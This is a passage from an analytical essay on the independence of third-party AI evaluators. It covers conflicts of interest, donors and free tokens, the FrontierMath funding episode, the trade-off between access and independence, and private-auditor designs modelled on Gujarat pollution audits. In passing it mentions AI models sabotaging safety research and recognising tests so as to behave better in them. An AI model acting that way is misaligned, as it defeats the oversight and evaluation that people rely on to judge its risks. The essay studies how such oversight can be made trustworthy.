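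He also objects to how the forum wrote the standard. AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, while the conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors takes about one. That comparison is a little unfair, because AEF-1 sets conditions for evaluations generally and conflicts of interest are only one part of it. His more serious complaint is that AEF-1 doesn't engage with the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields. Nearly all of its 39 references are about AI, and around a third are to work by the forum's own members. The omission matters because medicine learned about industry influence from a long history of biased studies.

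Medical journals also have the advantage of an editor, who can demand a fuller disclosure or refuse to publish. An evaluator that fills in its own checklist and publishes on its own website has no editor, and no change to the wording of AEF-1 could give it one.

### Jobs before, during and after an evaluation

AEF-1's employment question is in the present tense, so someone who left the company last month, has just finished consulting for it, or has an unanswered job offer from it can truthfully answer "no". Journals routinely consider past ties as well. *PNAS*, a general science journal, counts competing interests that arose in the 48 months before a paper's submission, and Bak-Coleman says that every conflict policy he has read includes a look-back period.

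He cites one researcher who consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion, is listed as a contributor to the system card for its GPT-4o model, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. He cites another who left OpenAI, joined METR, and worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI and other companies. That report's AEF-1 checklist omits the second researcher's recent employment at OpenAI. The examples show that a reader relying on the checklist would miss a tie that a journal would expect an author to declare, though neither shows that anyone softened a finding.

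The METR employee who had talked to Anthropic is a harder case. On its checklist, METR accurately answered "no" to the question about simultaneous employment, but it disclosed the talks elsewhere in the same report. According to Bot Mutiny, the employee received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the employee's work. Readers learned what they needed to know because METR chose to tell them, which reflects well on METR but shows a weakness in the checklist.

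The prospect of a job with the developer may compromise an evaluator's independence more than past employment there. A past employer may have nothing left to offer, unless the evaluator kept shares in the company. A prospective employer can offer a salary and equity, and both sides know this during the evaluation. A colleague's review can catch a slanted calculation, but it is less likely to catch questions the evaluator didn't ask or interviews they didn't request.

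Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), staff with a financial interest in an organisation do not take part in evaluating it. Whether a job offer counts depends on how Apollo interprets the rule, though an offer that includes equity surely should. An evaluator could go further and bar its staff from joining a company for a year after assessing it. That would weaken the incentive to favour a possible future employer, but it would also make recruitment somewhat harder.

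The general wording of section 2.4 is a partial defence of the forum. A job offer from the company under evaluation is plainly a potential conflict relevant to the evaluation, so an evaluator who hid one would break the standard even though no specific question mentions it. Bak-Coleman claims only that no specific prompt in the checklist would catch such cases. But a checklist exists to remind people of things they might not think to mention, and the forum could easily add a period of years and the words "or has discussed working".

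### A stake held by a competitor

Section 2.2 bars the company under evaluation from controlling its evaluator, but it does not mention that company's rivals. In principle, OpenAI could control the evaluator that assesses Anthropic while Anthropic controlled the one that assesses OpenAI, and that control alone would not violate the section. Each evaluator would still have to disclose any equity the competitor held in it.

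A milder version of this may already exist. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded evaluators. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements confirm the investment and the assessment agreement but do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still owns its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the assessment.

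Goodfire could be wholly independent of OpenAI and still have a conflict of interest, because a harsh report on OpenAI might please Anthropic, one of Goodfire's investors. Goodfire might also be too lenient, to avoid looking partisan. Anthropic's stake raises a confidentiality concern too, since Goodfire's staff may learn things about OpenAI that Anthropic would like to know. Definitions of independence that consider only the overseer and the developer miss these problems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), for instance, says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they are evaluating, or depend on it financially or operationally, a standard that does not cover a rival's stake in the evaluator.

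The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology face an equivalent problem when they write treatment guidelines. They treat a panel member's tie to a drug company as relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one covered by the guidelines. The member may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations. A similar rule would let Goodfire examine OpenAI's models and report its measurements, while an evaluator with no OpenAI rival among its investors judged whether the risk was acceptable. This would keep Goodfire's expertise, which matters when few organisations can do the work, but it would not solve the problem of confidentiality.

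### Relatives, friends and future access

Bak-Coleman illustrates several loopholes with a hypothetical brother and sister who start an AI company. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an organisation to evaluate the company. During the evaluation she offers him a job at four times his salary. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would reveal any of these conflicts.

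METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That answer is sufficient under a rule that covers only current positions, but a rule that also covered prospective positions would require the date on which discussions about his joining the board began.

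Friendship is harder to regulate because it is unclear how close two people must be before their friendship creates a conflict of interest. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) quotes this statement and praises METR's candour, but says accountants would generally have a conflict if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. He thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under that standard.

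The comparison with accountants sets a demanding standard, and METR did not originally invite it. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. But METR's role has grown since then, and people now rely on its judgement of evidence they cannot see. A disclaimer about the word "audit" does little to help them. Some remedies would also be fairly easy. METR could move to an office without AI company staff, which would be much easier than asking its employees to give up their friends.

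Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot address future access, which a developer can grant or withhold depending on how much it liked the last report. A better questionnaire would not help much, because almost every evaluator hopes to be invited back and so would give the same answer.

### Donors and free model use

METR gets most of its income from donations. It says its supporters include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. It earns a small part of its income from a contract to provide technical assistance to the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and its *Why donate?* adds that it cannot take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. A ban on company money alone would be weaker, because many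 of these employees have become rich enough to fund an evaluator themselves.

The rule addresses a real danger. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, describes how AI companies' money might reach their overseers. Effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, made AI safety one of their main causes, and some went to work for AI companies. The companies became enormously valuable, and their employees' wealth is now reaching organisations that evaluate the companies.

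METR's rule blocks donations that a current employee gives directly or tells someone else to give. It does not mention investors. Bak-Coleman's last loophole also concerns investors, because AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. Gyges traces one route from investors to METR. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main backers are investors in Anthropic, financed a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme gave METR ten million dollars. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but says he cannot prove it.

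The funding route matters less than it seems to if nobody along it can threaten METR. An investor who wanted to soften METR's reports would have to work through a foundation and then through RAND, with no obvious way to reward a particular finding. An investor who has paid for AI safety work may not want softer reports anyway. Funders more plausibly influence which organisations exist, because those who share a view of AI will tend to support evaluators who share it too. AEF-1 could require evaluators to list any major donor with a known stake in a developer, which would at least let readers judge this influence.

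Free model use can be worth a lot of money. METR describes the tokens it receives as "significant" and says that it uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges notes that tokens are AI companies' main product and estimates that METR could resell its tokens for many millions of dollars, though he is sure it never would. In his view, an organisation that refuses cash and accepts such a gift may be behaving reasonably, but it is not independent.

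How free tokens affect an evaluator's independence depends largely on what the evaluator uses them for. When METR tests Anthropic's model, free use of the model is a form of access, like the desk that a company lends its accountants. Charging for it would only limit how many tests METR could run. When METR uses the tokens to write software or study something else, Anthropic is subsidising METR's general work, and METR would have to find the money elsewhere if the subsidy ended. The tokens in the Anthropic assessment fall between these cases, since METR mostly used them to analyse data it had gathered during the assessment.

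Apollo Research takes almost the opposite approach. It generally charges a fair market fee to the organisations it works for, including those it evaluates, but refuses miscellaneous grants or investments from them outside those contracts. Its fees would break METR's rule, and the tokens METR accepts for general research look very much like the grants Apollo refuses. Apollo's approach has the advantage of tying each payment to a specific piece of work, while METR's has the advantage that METR has no fee to lose. METR could get some of both advantages by publishing the value of the tokens each company gives it and paying for any it uses outside evaluations. Several companies supply METR with tokens, so no single company could stop all of its work, but only Anthropic can give it access to an unreleased Anthropic model.

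### FrontierMath

Benchmarks raise the same questions about money and access, with the added problem that a company may see the answers. Bansal and Maini argued in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (November 2024) that private organisations that build evaluations have financial incentives and conflicts of interest that can bias the results even when everyone acts in good faith.

A prominent example emerged within two months. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI, which keeps most of them secret so that models cannot learn the answers. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored far higher on the benchmark than any earlier model. In January 2025, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from disclosing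 the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's role.

Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Nobody showed that OpenAI had broken this promise, but outsiders could not check, and OpenAI's rivals did not have the same access. Even without training on the problems, a company can study a benchmark to learn which skills it tests.

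Epoch AI's failure was partly editorial, because a funder that controls whether an evaluator may mention the funding has removed the information readers need to allow for it. AEF-1, which came out eleven months later, requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts of interest, and concealed funding by the company under evaluation is a clear example. The most useful safeguard was a separate set of problems that Epoch AI said it was withholding from OpenAI. If a model does much better on problems its developer has seen than on equally hard ones it has not, something is wrong. That comparison works regardless of anyone's motives and does not depend on a verbal promise.

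### The charge of a shared ideology

As companies began looking for outside evaluators in September 2026, the dispute over independence became political. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluation groups were too closely tied to the leading AI companies. Critics singled out individuals at METR for their ties to both effective altruism and the companies they would be evaluating.

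Bak-Coleman makes a broader version of the charge, describing a system in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities create evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. For example, one of METR's board members was also a founding adviser to Transluce, and the head of Guidelight, another evaluation organisation, previously advised OpenAI and worked at a philanthropic fund linked to effective altruism. Bak-Coleman allows for a few exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. He asks readers to imagine the same structure with oil companies in place of AI companies.

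This criticism combines two different accusations. If evaluators are too friendly with the companies, their reports will probably be too lenient. If they belong to a movement that fears advanced AI, their reports will probably be too alarmist, at least about the dangers that worry the movement. Both could be true of different people, or of one person on different subjects, but a list of connections is not enough to tell whether a report is too lenient or too alarmist. That would require comparing the evaluators' findings with those of people outside the network who had seen the same evidence.

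A shared outlook probably affects which questions evaluators ask more than the answers they reach. Evaluators who worry most about losing control of AI will spend their time on sabotage and deception, and may do that work scrupulously while nobody examines discrimination or harm to children. A conflict-of-interest form would not reveal a shared outlook, because evaluators can hold the same beliefs as a company's staff without owning shares or having relatives there. The forum's open letter recommends that companies admit several evaluators with different viewpoints and expertise, which is a better remedy than disclosure as long as the differences are real.

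METR has answered part of the charge by saying that it takes no money from the frontier companies. AI companies and safety officials respond that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. This explains why the ties exist and is a good reason not to ban everyone who has them, but it does not show that the ties are harmless. It also does not answer Bak-Coleman's point that the public has to accept the arrangement as legitimate, whatever the intentions of the people in it.

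Others would change who does the evaluating. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, which would make the conflict in the Goodfire case a central feature of the system. *The AI Eval Political Economy* recommends separating technical testing from political advocacy. It warns that funding links and personal histories give opponents of regulation "readily available and very effective political ammunition". It proposes that evaluators become ordinary for-profit companies with less of a mission, and that governments and civil society groups with no stake in the industry decide what they should test. A firm without a cause would be harder to accuse of ideology, but it would need customers, and if those were AI companies, people would suspect that their fees influenced its findings.

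Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, gives a different answer in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that the science of measuring whether AI might escape human control is too young for anyone to develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Published evidence also makes an evaluator's friends and donors matter less, because a sceptic can check the reasoning without trusting the evaluator. In METR's assessment of Anthropic six weeks later, readers could check the reasoning for only a minority of the most informative evidence. They had to trust METR for the rest, so they had good reason to care who its friends and donors were.

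## The argument that access and independence exclude each other

Friendships, job offers and donors tie some evaluators to developers more than others, and an evaluator that tried could cut most of these ties. But any outsider who wants to look inside a company needs the company's permission, however clean the outsider's finances are. The argument that access and independence exclude each other starts from this dependence:

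1. Serious oversight of a developer needs deep access to its models, records and staff.
2. The developer owns that access and may withdraw it.
3. An overseer who wants the developer to renew its access will avoid giving offence.
4. Therefore deep access costs the overseer its independence.

Gyges applies this argument to Anthropic's plan to host METR. He writes that METR's staff will know that Anthropic can throw them out if they don't "play nice", whereas no company can opt out of oversight that the law requires. Brundage and colleagues say more gently that assessors may soften their findings because future access depends on cooperative relations. Several of them work at METR, so METR's critics are not the only ones who have this worry, although they note that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim in the paper.

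The word "costs" in the conclusion could refer to a large or a small loss of independence. An overseer who buries a dangerous finding to keep its access has lost its independence in any useful sense, while one who cuts a sarcastic sentence from a report has lost very little. If the premises are true, deep access takes away some independence, but whether the two exclude each other depends on how much.

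### Whether serious oversight needs deep access

This is mostly true of questions about a company's conduct. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that risks from a developer's internal systems and practices are difficult and sometimes impossible to evaluate from material the developer can safely share outside the company.

The premise is less true of products already on sale, where independent researchers have used ordinary accounts to find dozens of flaws. To learn whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili, a researcher mainly needs an account and a doctor who speaks Swahili. So the premise holds for only part of oversight, though that part includes detecting sabotaged training runs and unreported incidents.

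Deep access is not enough either. Gyges notes that Anthropic employs thousands of people while METR has about 35 employees, and he thinks only a tiny fraction of those 35 evaluate models. Even with permission to read everything, a team that small would read very little of it.

### Who can withdraw access

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) praises third-party evaluation as "distinctively independent" because evaluators lack commercial and contractual entanglement with developers. The same section says that these evaluators need access to developers' models and permission to assess them. Both statements are reasonable, but a developer's permission is itself an entanglement and usually comes with a contract.

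Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier companies largely decide what an evaluation covers, who carries it out, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret the results. A company typically volunteers for an outside evaluation or commissions it, and controls the terms in both cases.

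A developer can use this control to refuse to let an evaluator in, narrow the work once it has begun, or decline to invite the evaluator back. Anthropic narrowed METR's work in 2026 when it dropped the planned check of its computing power. That summer, by contrast, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, more time to investigate the incident involving Hugging Face. The investigators had planned two days on site. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, they got six because OpenAI agreed to further visits to clear up questions and fix limitations in earlier versions of their report. OpenAI behaved well, but the investigators still needed its agreement to finish the job properly.

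A good contract can limit some of this. Charnock, Williams and colleagues expect clear access rights to deter a developer from imposing restrictions in the middle of a review. They also want developers to grant further requests for information unless there is a specific reason to refuse, and to tell the evaluator that reason. Even with both provisions, a company can still let the contract expire and hire a more agreeable evaluator.

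Developers have this power because of current law and custom, and both can change. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit, although a developer may still be able to replace an auditor whose report it disliked.

The premise also applies to people with hardly any access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models can lose even that. An academic with an ordinary account therefore has less to lose than an evaluator who works in the developer's offices, but has the same kind of reason to be careful.

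### The price of a frank report

A simple model can make precise how much an overseer has to lose. Suppose an overseer has found something the developer will dislike. Reporting it frankly brings the overseer a benefit b, which might include a better reputation, the approval of its donors and a clear conscience. There is also a probability p that the developer will respond by ending the overseer's access, which is worth v a year. The overseer cares somewhat less about later years, so it multiplies the value of each successive year by another factor of d, a number between 0 and 1.

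If access ends, the overseer loses v·d next year, v·d² the year after, and so on, for a total of v·d/(1−d). The expected loss from frankness is p times that total, so frankness is worthwhile if b is at least p·v·d/(1−d).

Suppose v = 1, so that the unit of value is one year of access, with d = 0.9 and p = 0.2. The future years are then worth 9 in total, and a 20% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 1.8. The overseer will be frank only if frankness is worth more than 1.8 years of access. If the developer cannot withdraw access, p and the expected loss are both 0, so any benefit makes frankness worthwhile.

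The argument is right that an overseer has more reason to protect deep access than shallow access, because deep access is worth more. An academic whose account is worth only 0.1 a year would have an expected loss of 0.18, a tenth of the insider's.

But the length of the relationship matters just as much. An insider with full access and only one year left would also lose 0.18. A fixed term, after which the evaluator must leave regardless of what it has reported, could therefore greatly reduce what it loses by being frank. The drawback is that evaluators would leave just as they had learned how the company works.

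A frank report about one company may also make other developers less willing to grant access. Suppose it creates a 10% chance of losing equally valuable access at each of three others. That adds 2.7 to the expected loss and brings it to 4.5. An evaluator that works across the whole industry depends less on any single company, but it could lose more from a reputation for being difficult.

The developer's incentives affect p. A company that ejects its evaluator the week after a damning report looks as if it has something to hide. Quietly failing to renew the evaluator's agreement does much less damage to the company's reputation, and outsiders may never learn why it happened.

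Publishing the evidence affects b. Cotra argues that when evaluators explain their evidence and methods, outsiders can more easily tell which evaluators are competent and hard-hitting, and companies find it harder to get away with using overly friendly ones. A frank evaluator then gains more in reputation, and a company gains less by replacing it with a friendlier one.

In the model, a report is either frank or not, but an evaluator makes this choice sentence by sentence. If an evaluator discovers that an AI model is sabotaging safety research, the benefit of publishing that is enormous, and few evaluators would keep quiet to protect next year's access. The benefit of including a remark about one team's carelessness is small, and even a slight risk of annoying the company may outweigh it. So evaluators will probably start by softening unflattering details that seem dispensable. This is less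 alarming than a cover-up, but readers may need those details to judge whether to believe the company's reassurances.

Developers could also end up with lenient evaluators even if every report were sincere. Suppose a company starts with ten evaluators, five of them frank by temperament and five gentle. If it always renews the gentle ones and has an 80% chance each year of renewing each frank one, after five years it will on average have kept all five gentle evaluators and fewer than two of the frank ones. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, which would address this problem better than asking evaluators to be brave.

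### What METR left out

The most direct evidence that evaluators restrain themselves is METR's account of how it produced its *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026. For that report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered METR's detailed questionnaire about their models' capabilities, their internal use of AI and their monitoring. Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that the answers included information that was not in public documents. METR wrote that it needed good relationships with the companies, that there was an option to exit silently, and that it left out unflattering statements.

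These features fit the model closely. An evaluator needs good relationships because it hopes for future access, which is the v·d/(1−d) term in the calculation. A company that can leave without the public hearing about it risks little embarrassment, so its threat to withdraw is more credible. The missing statements are the kind of softening the model predicts.

METR volunteered this account, and an evaluator has no obvious reason to invent such a weakness, so it is good evidence that the restraint was real. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect was, because readers cannot see the statements METR removed. Even METR, which can see them, cannot count the questions its staff never thought to ask because they had learned what irritates companies.

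The account supports the claim that evaluators avoid giving offence in small ways, but it is not an admission that METR hid dangers. An unflattering statement may have no bearing on risk, and an editor might cut it for being unfair or beside the point. The argument holds only if evaluators avoid giving offence in ways that change what readers would conclude.

### Frank reports from inside

Two other METR reviews count against the argument. Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models in August 2026, and METR reviewed two sections of it on very different terms.

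One section of Anthropic's risk report concerned misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

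The other section concerned the risks of using AI to automate AI research. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive other non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR's published terms for this review mention no veto.

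METR therefore had more editorial freedom in the review for which it had more access. If more access always meant less independence, METR would have had less editorial freedom in that review. The lightweight review shows that an overseer can have little access and little formal independence at the same time.

METR also used its freedom to disagree. It accepted that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Evaluators who cared only about keeping their access could easily have left that out.

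This is only one case, and the circumstances were unusually favourable. Anthropic had announced METR's employee-like access three weeks earlier, during a public debate about whether developers could police themselves. Expelling METR in November would have badly damaged the company's reputation, so p was probably close to its lowest possible value. The terms had also improved partly because the two engagements began at different times. Jurkovic and colleagues explain that their engagement began before the October announcement and that they expect different terms in future. A harder test will come when a contract is due for renewal and fewer people are paying attention.

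### How detection and disclosure combine

An overseer with deep access may find more problems but report a smaller share of them. To compare what a reader learns from each kind of overseer, suppose that a developer has a 30% chance of having a serious problem and that no overseer raises false alarms. A report is clean if it mentions no serious problem, either because the overseer found none or because it found one and didn't report it.

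| Overseer | Problems it detects | Findings it reports | Problems the public hears about | Chance of a problem after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 40% | All | 40% | 20% |
| Discreet insider | 90% | Half | 45% | 19% |
| Frank insider | 90% | All | 90% | 4% |

The last column is easiest to check by imagining 100 developers, 30 of which have a serious problem. The outsider exposes 12 of the 30 and gives clean reports to the other 88 developers. Of those reports, 18 are misleading, or about 20%. The discreet insider finds 27 problems and reports 13.5 on average, so 16.5 of its 86.5 clean reports are misleading, or 19%. The frank insider reports all 27 problems it finds, so 3 of its 73 clean reports are misleading, or 4%.

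The discreet insider knows more than twice as much as the outsider, but its clean report is hardly more informative, because the public hears about a problem only if the overseer both finds it and reports it. The insider has a 90% chance of finding a problem and a 50% chance of then reporting it, so the public has only a 45% chance of hearing about it. If the insider reported less than about 44% of its findings, the public would learn more from the outsider.

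The share of problems exposed is the share the overseer detects multiplied by the share of those it reports, so improving one is worth more when the other is high. Raising detection from 40% to 90% exposes another 50 problems in every hundred if the overseer reports everything, but only 25 if it reports half. A developer therefore wastes much of the access it gives if it discourages frank reports, and guaranteeing an evaluator's freedom to publish does little if the evaluator has seen nothing.

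Nobody has measured these percentages for real overseers. The outsider's 40% may be too high for problems inside the company, or for models that can recognise a test and behave better in it. An insider who withholds half of its serious findings is badly compromised, and METR's account does not suggest anything like that. An insider who detects 90% of serious problems and reports nine-tenths of them leaves about an 8% chance of a serious problem, well below the outsider's 20%. If self-restraint mostly affects minor details, the benefit of deep access far outweighs the loss of independence.

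The table also leaves out what the discreet insider can tell the developer in private. The insider still finds 27 of the 30 problems and can report all 27 to the developer, which is a great help to a developer that wants to fix them. The public benefits too, but it cannot tell which developers acted on the advice, and the developers that most need public pressure are the least likely to have acted on it.

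Employing both kinds of overseer helps somewhat. If the outsider's discoveries are unrelated to what the discreet insider finds and withholds, only 33% of problems go unreported, and two clean reports lower the chance of a problem to about 12%. That is lower than with either overseer alone, but three times the 4% that remains after a clean report from a frank insider. Treating the discoveries as unrelated is optimistic, because an outsider will tend to find the more obvious problems, which the insider was more likely to report anyway.

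### How access can make an overseer more independent

According to this argument, a developer can use access to influence an overseer. But an overseer without access also depends on the developer, because the developer chooses what evidence the overseer sees.

For example, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025, working from drafts and other materials that Anthropic shared. It then followed up on the arguments in the drafts and obtained more non-public evidence, in writing and in conversation. Both organisations revised their documents several times. METR was free to find the evidence unconvincing, but the evidence came from the company it was reviewing. METR expected that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

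An evaluator's findings can depend heavily on who chooses the evidence. Suppose a company has run ten internal safety tests, three of which went badly, and an evaluator has time to examine five. If the evaluator picks five at random, the chance of missing all three bad results is 1 in 12. If the company picks, it can hide all three, and even an honest evaluator would then write a misleading report. Rules about the evaluator's shares, friends or job offers would not have prevented this, but access to all ten results probably would have.

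Charnock and colleagues make this point in their earlier paper on levels of access, writing that wider access lets evaluators assess systems with greater independence. One reason is that outsiders with continuing access to the same version of a model can repeat an evaluation themselves, so the developer can no longer disclose only its best runs. Evaluators also need to be able to identify the version they are testing, because otherwise they have to take the developer's word for it. *Ensuring mutual privacy* warns that a developer could swap one version for another between the evaluation and the release, since the version that does best in an audit may not be the one that sells best.

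Access to staff has a similar effect. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that evaluators who can question employees directly can compare the company's formal account with what employees have experienced, and so be more confident that nobody is withholding anything important. A company also has less control over how evidence is interpreted when the evaluator has seen the originals. When METR assessed how much AI was accelerating research and development at Anthropic, it reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. A summary written by the company might have included only one of those interpretations.

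Brundage and colleagues build the same idea into a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company at the lower levels, take less for granted at the higher ones, and can rule out significant deception by the company at the top. On this scale, deeper access allows auditors to stop trusting the company they are auditing, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

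Anthropic gives a related reason for inviting evaluators in, which is to close the gap between their understanding of its systems and its own. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its arrangement favourably, but the reason is sound, because a company can most easily mislead an overseer about things that only the company knows.

More access does not guarantee that evaluators choose their own evidence. An evaluator with permission to open every file may still ask only the questions that people inside the company find interesting. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves around evaluators, or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators cannot see. Kalkar and colleagues object more broadly that as evaluators working inside frontier companies become the normal model, evaluation on the companies' terms will come to seem normal too, and independent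 evaluation will serve a narrow purpose centred on developers.

Even so, the counter-argument weakens the inference that an overseer with access depends on the developer. Access makes an overseer less dependent on the developer for evidence, and it makes the overseer more dependent on the developer's good opinion only if the developer can take that access away.

### The premise to defeat

One way to avoid the conflict between access and independence is to give up deep access, but the public would then have to settle for something like the outsider's 20% and lose the outsider's best protection against selected evidence. Another is to rely on evaluators to be frank regardless of the consequences. Some will be, as METR's disagreement with Anthropic suggests. But a company that can choose its evaluators does not need to intimidate the frank ones, because it can let their contracts end.

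The argument therefore has to be answered by limiting the developer's power to withdraw access. The developer can keep owning its models and records, and can still exclude an evaluator who leaks secrets or breaks security rules. It only has to lose the power to make access depend on what the overseer reports. Without that power, p is zero, and the overseer can be frank however valuable its access is and however long it hopes to keep it.

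That would defeat this argument, but working closely with a company would still carry some dangers. Charnock, Williams and colleagues acknowledge that long-term proximity could threaten evaluators' independence, and suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company periodically review the findings.

Few arrangements will remove the developer's power completely. A law that guarantees access could do so, if the company also can't choose a more agreeable overseer each year. Other arrangements can still discourage the developer from using its power, for example by requiring it to explain publicly why an evaluator left. In the model, a rule that cut p from 20% to 5% would lower the expected loss from a frank report from 1.8 years of access to 0.45. An evaluator would then need to value a frank report at about five months of access, instead of nearly two years.

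## Private auditors: who picks, pays and licenses them

A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one whose reports it dislikes. Governments can take away that power while still leaving audits to private firms. In the usual design, the auditor gets confidential access to the company and publishes a conclusion. Rules determine who picks the auditor, who pays it, and who may do the work, instead of leaving the developer and auditor to decide.

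Rules on selection and payment lower the chance that an auditor loses its position for writing a frank report (p in the earlier model). Licensing adds a penalty for leniency, because an auditor that is too lenient can lose its licence. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors to government ones because governments struggle to recruit and keep specialists, and because they do not want one institution to hold all the power over AI oversight. They would still have public authorities set the rules and punish negligent auditors.

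### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on such rules comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. A private firm visits the plant in three seasons, measures its pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. A plant that submits no audit can lose its water and electricity, so it has a strong reason to let an auditor in. But the plant chooses and pays the auditor.

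In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found this system largely corrupt. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than a proper set of measurements would have cost at most plants. Some auditors evidently reported readings they had never taken.

On paper, auditors already faced strict rules. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years and limited it to 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

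The researchers and the regulator then randomly picked half of 473 plants within two industrial regions and changed the audit market for them. Each of these plants had to use a randomly assigned auditor. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee that covered the measurements and left a modest profit. Technical agencies made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, and auditors knew that the chance of such a check was 20%. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy in these checks.

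Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, which leaves roughly 6%. Average pollution at the plants under the new rules fell by 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution readings follow a bell curve, that would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made most of the reduction.

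Some auditors worked for both groups of plants at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. This is encouraging for AI, where much of the dispute about evaluators concerns their friendships and beliefs.

The experiment cannot show which change improved the audits, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues offer some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. The old system already had licensing and compulsory rotation, yet nearly three in ten audits were false, which suggests that those two rules were not enough on their own. The threat of losing a licence deters few auditors if nobody checks their work. It may have become more effective under the new rules, because an auditor who earned a decent fee and expected checks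 had more to lose.

### From 473 plants to six developers

A flat fee from a central pool would carry over to AI most easily, since it does not depend on how many companies there are or on what the auditor measures. Random assignment is harder in a small market. If five firms are competent to audit frontier developers, and three of them do other business with the developer being audited, only two are left to choose from. If one of them does the audit and the other rechecks it, the second has a reason to be lenient, because their roles may be reversed next year. Gujarat used separate technical agencies for the repeat visits, and an AI scheme would probably need them too.

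The rechecks would also have to work differently. An auditor in Gujarat took many readings at many plants, so a few bad readings soon exposed it. An AI auditor might complete one audit a year, so a second team that rechecked a fifth of all audits would reach it about once in five years. Rechecking some findings from every audit would be better. If an auditor had softened five of its 50 findings, a team that rechecked ten at random would have a 69% chance of picking at least one of the five.

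That only works for findings that somebody else can repeat. Pollution readings have a legal limit, and another engineer with the same instrument should get roughly the same number. Another team can also rerun a test of how often a model helps with a cyberattack. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether managers take safety warnings seriously. If their pay depended on agreeing with each other, they would have a reason to avoid such questions or give the conventional answer.

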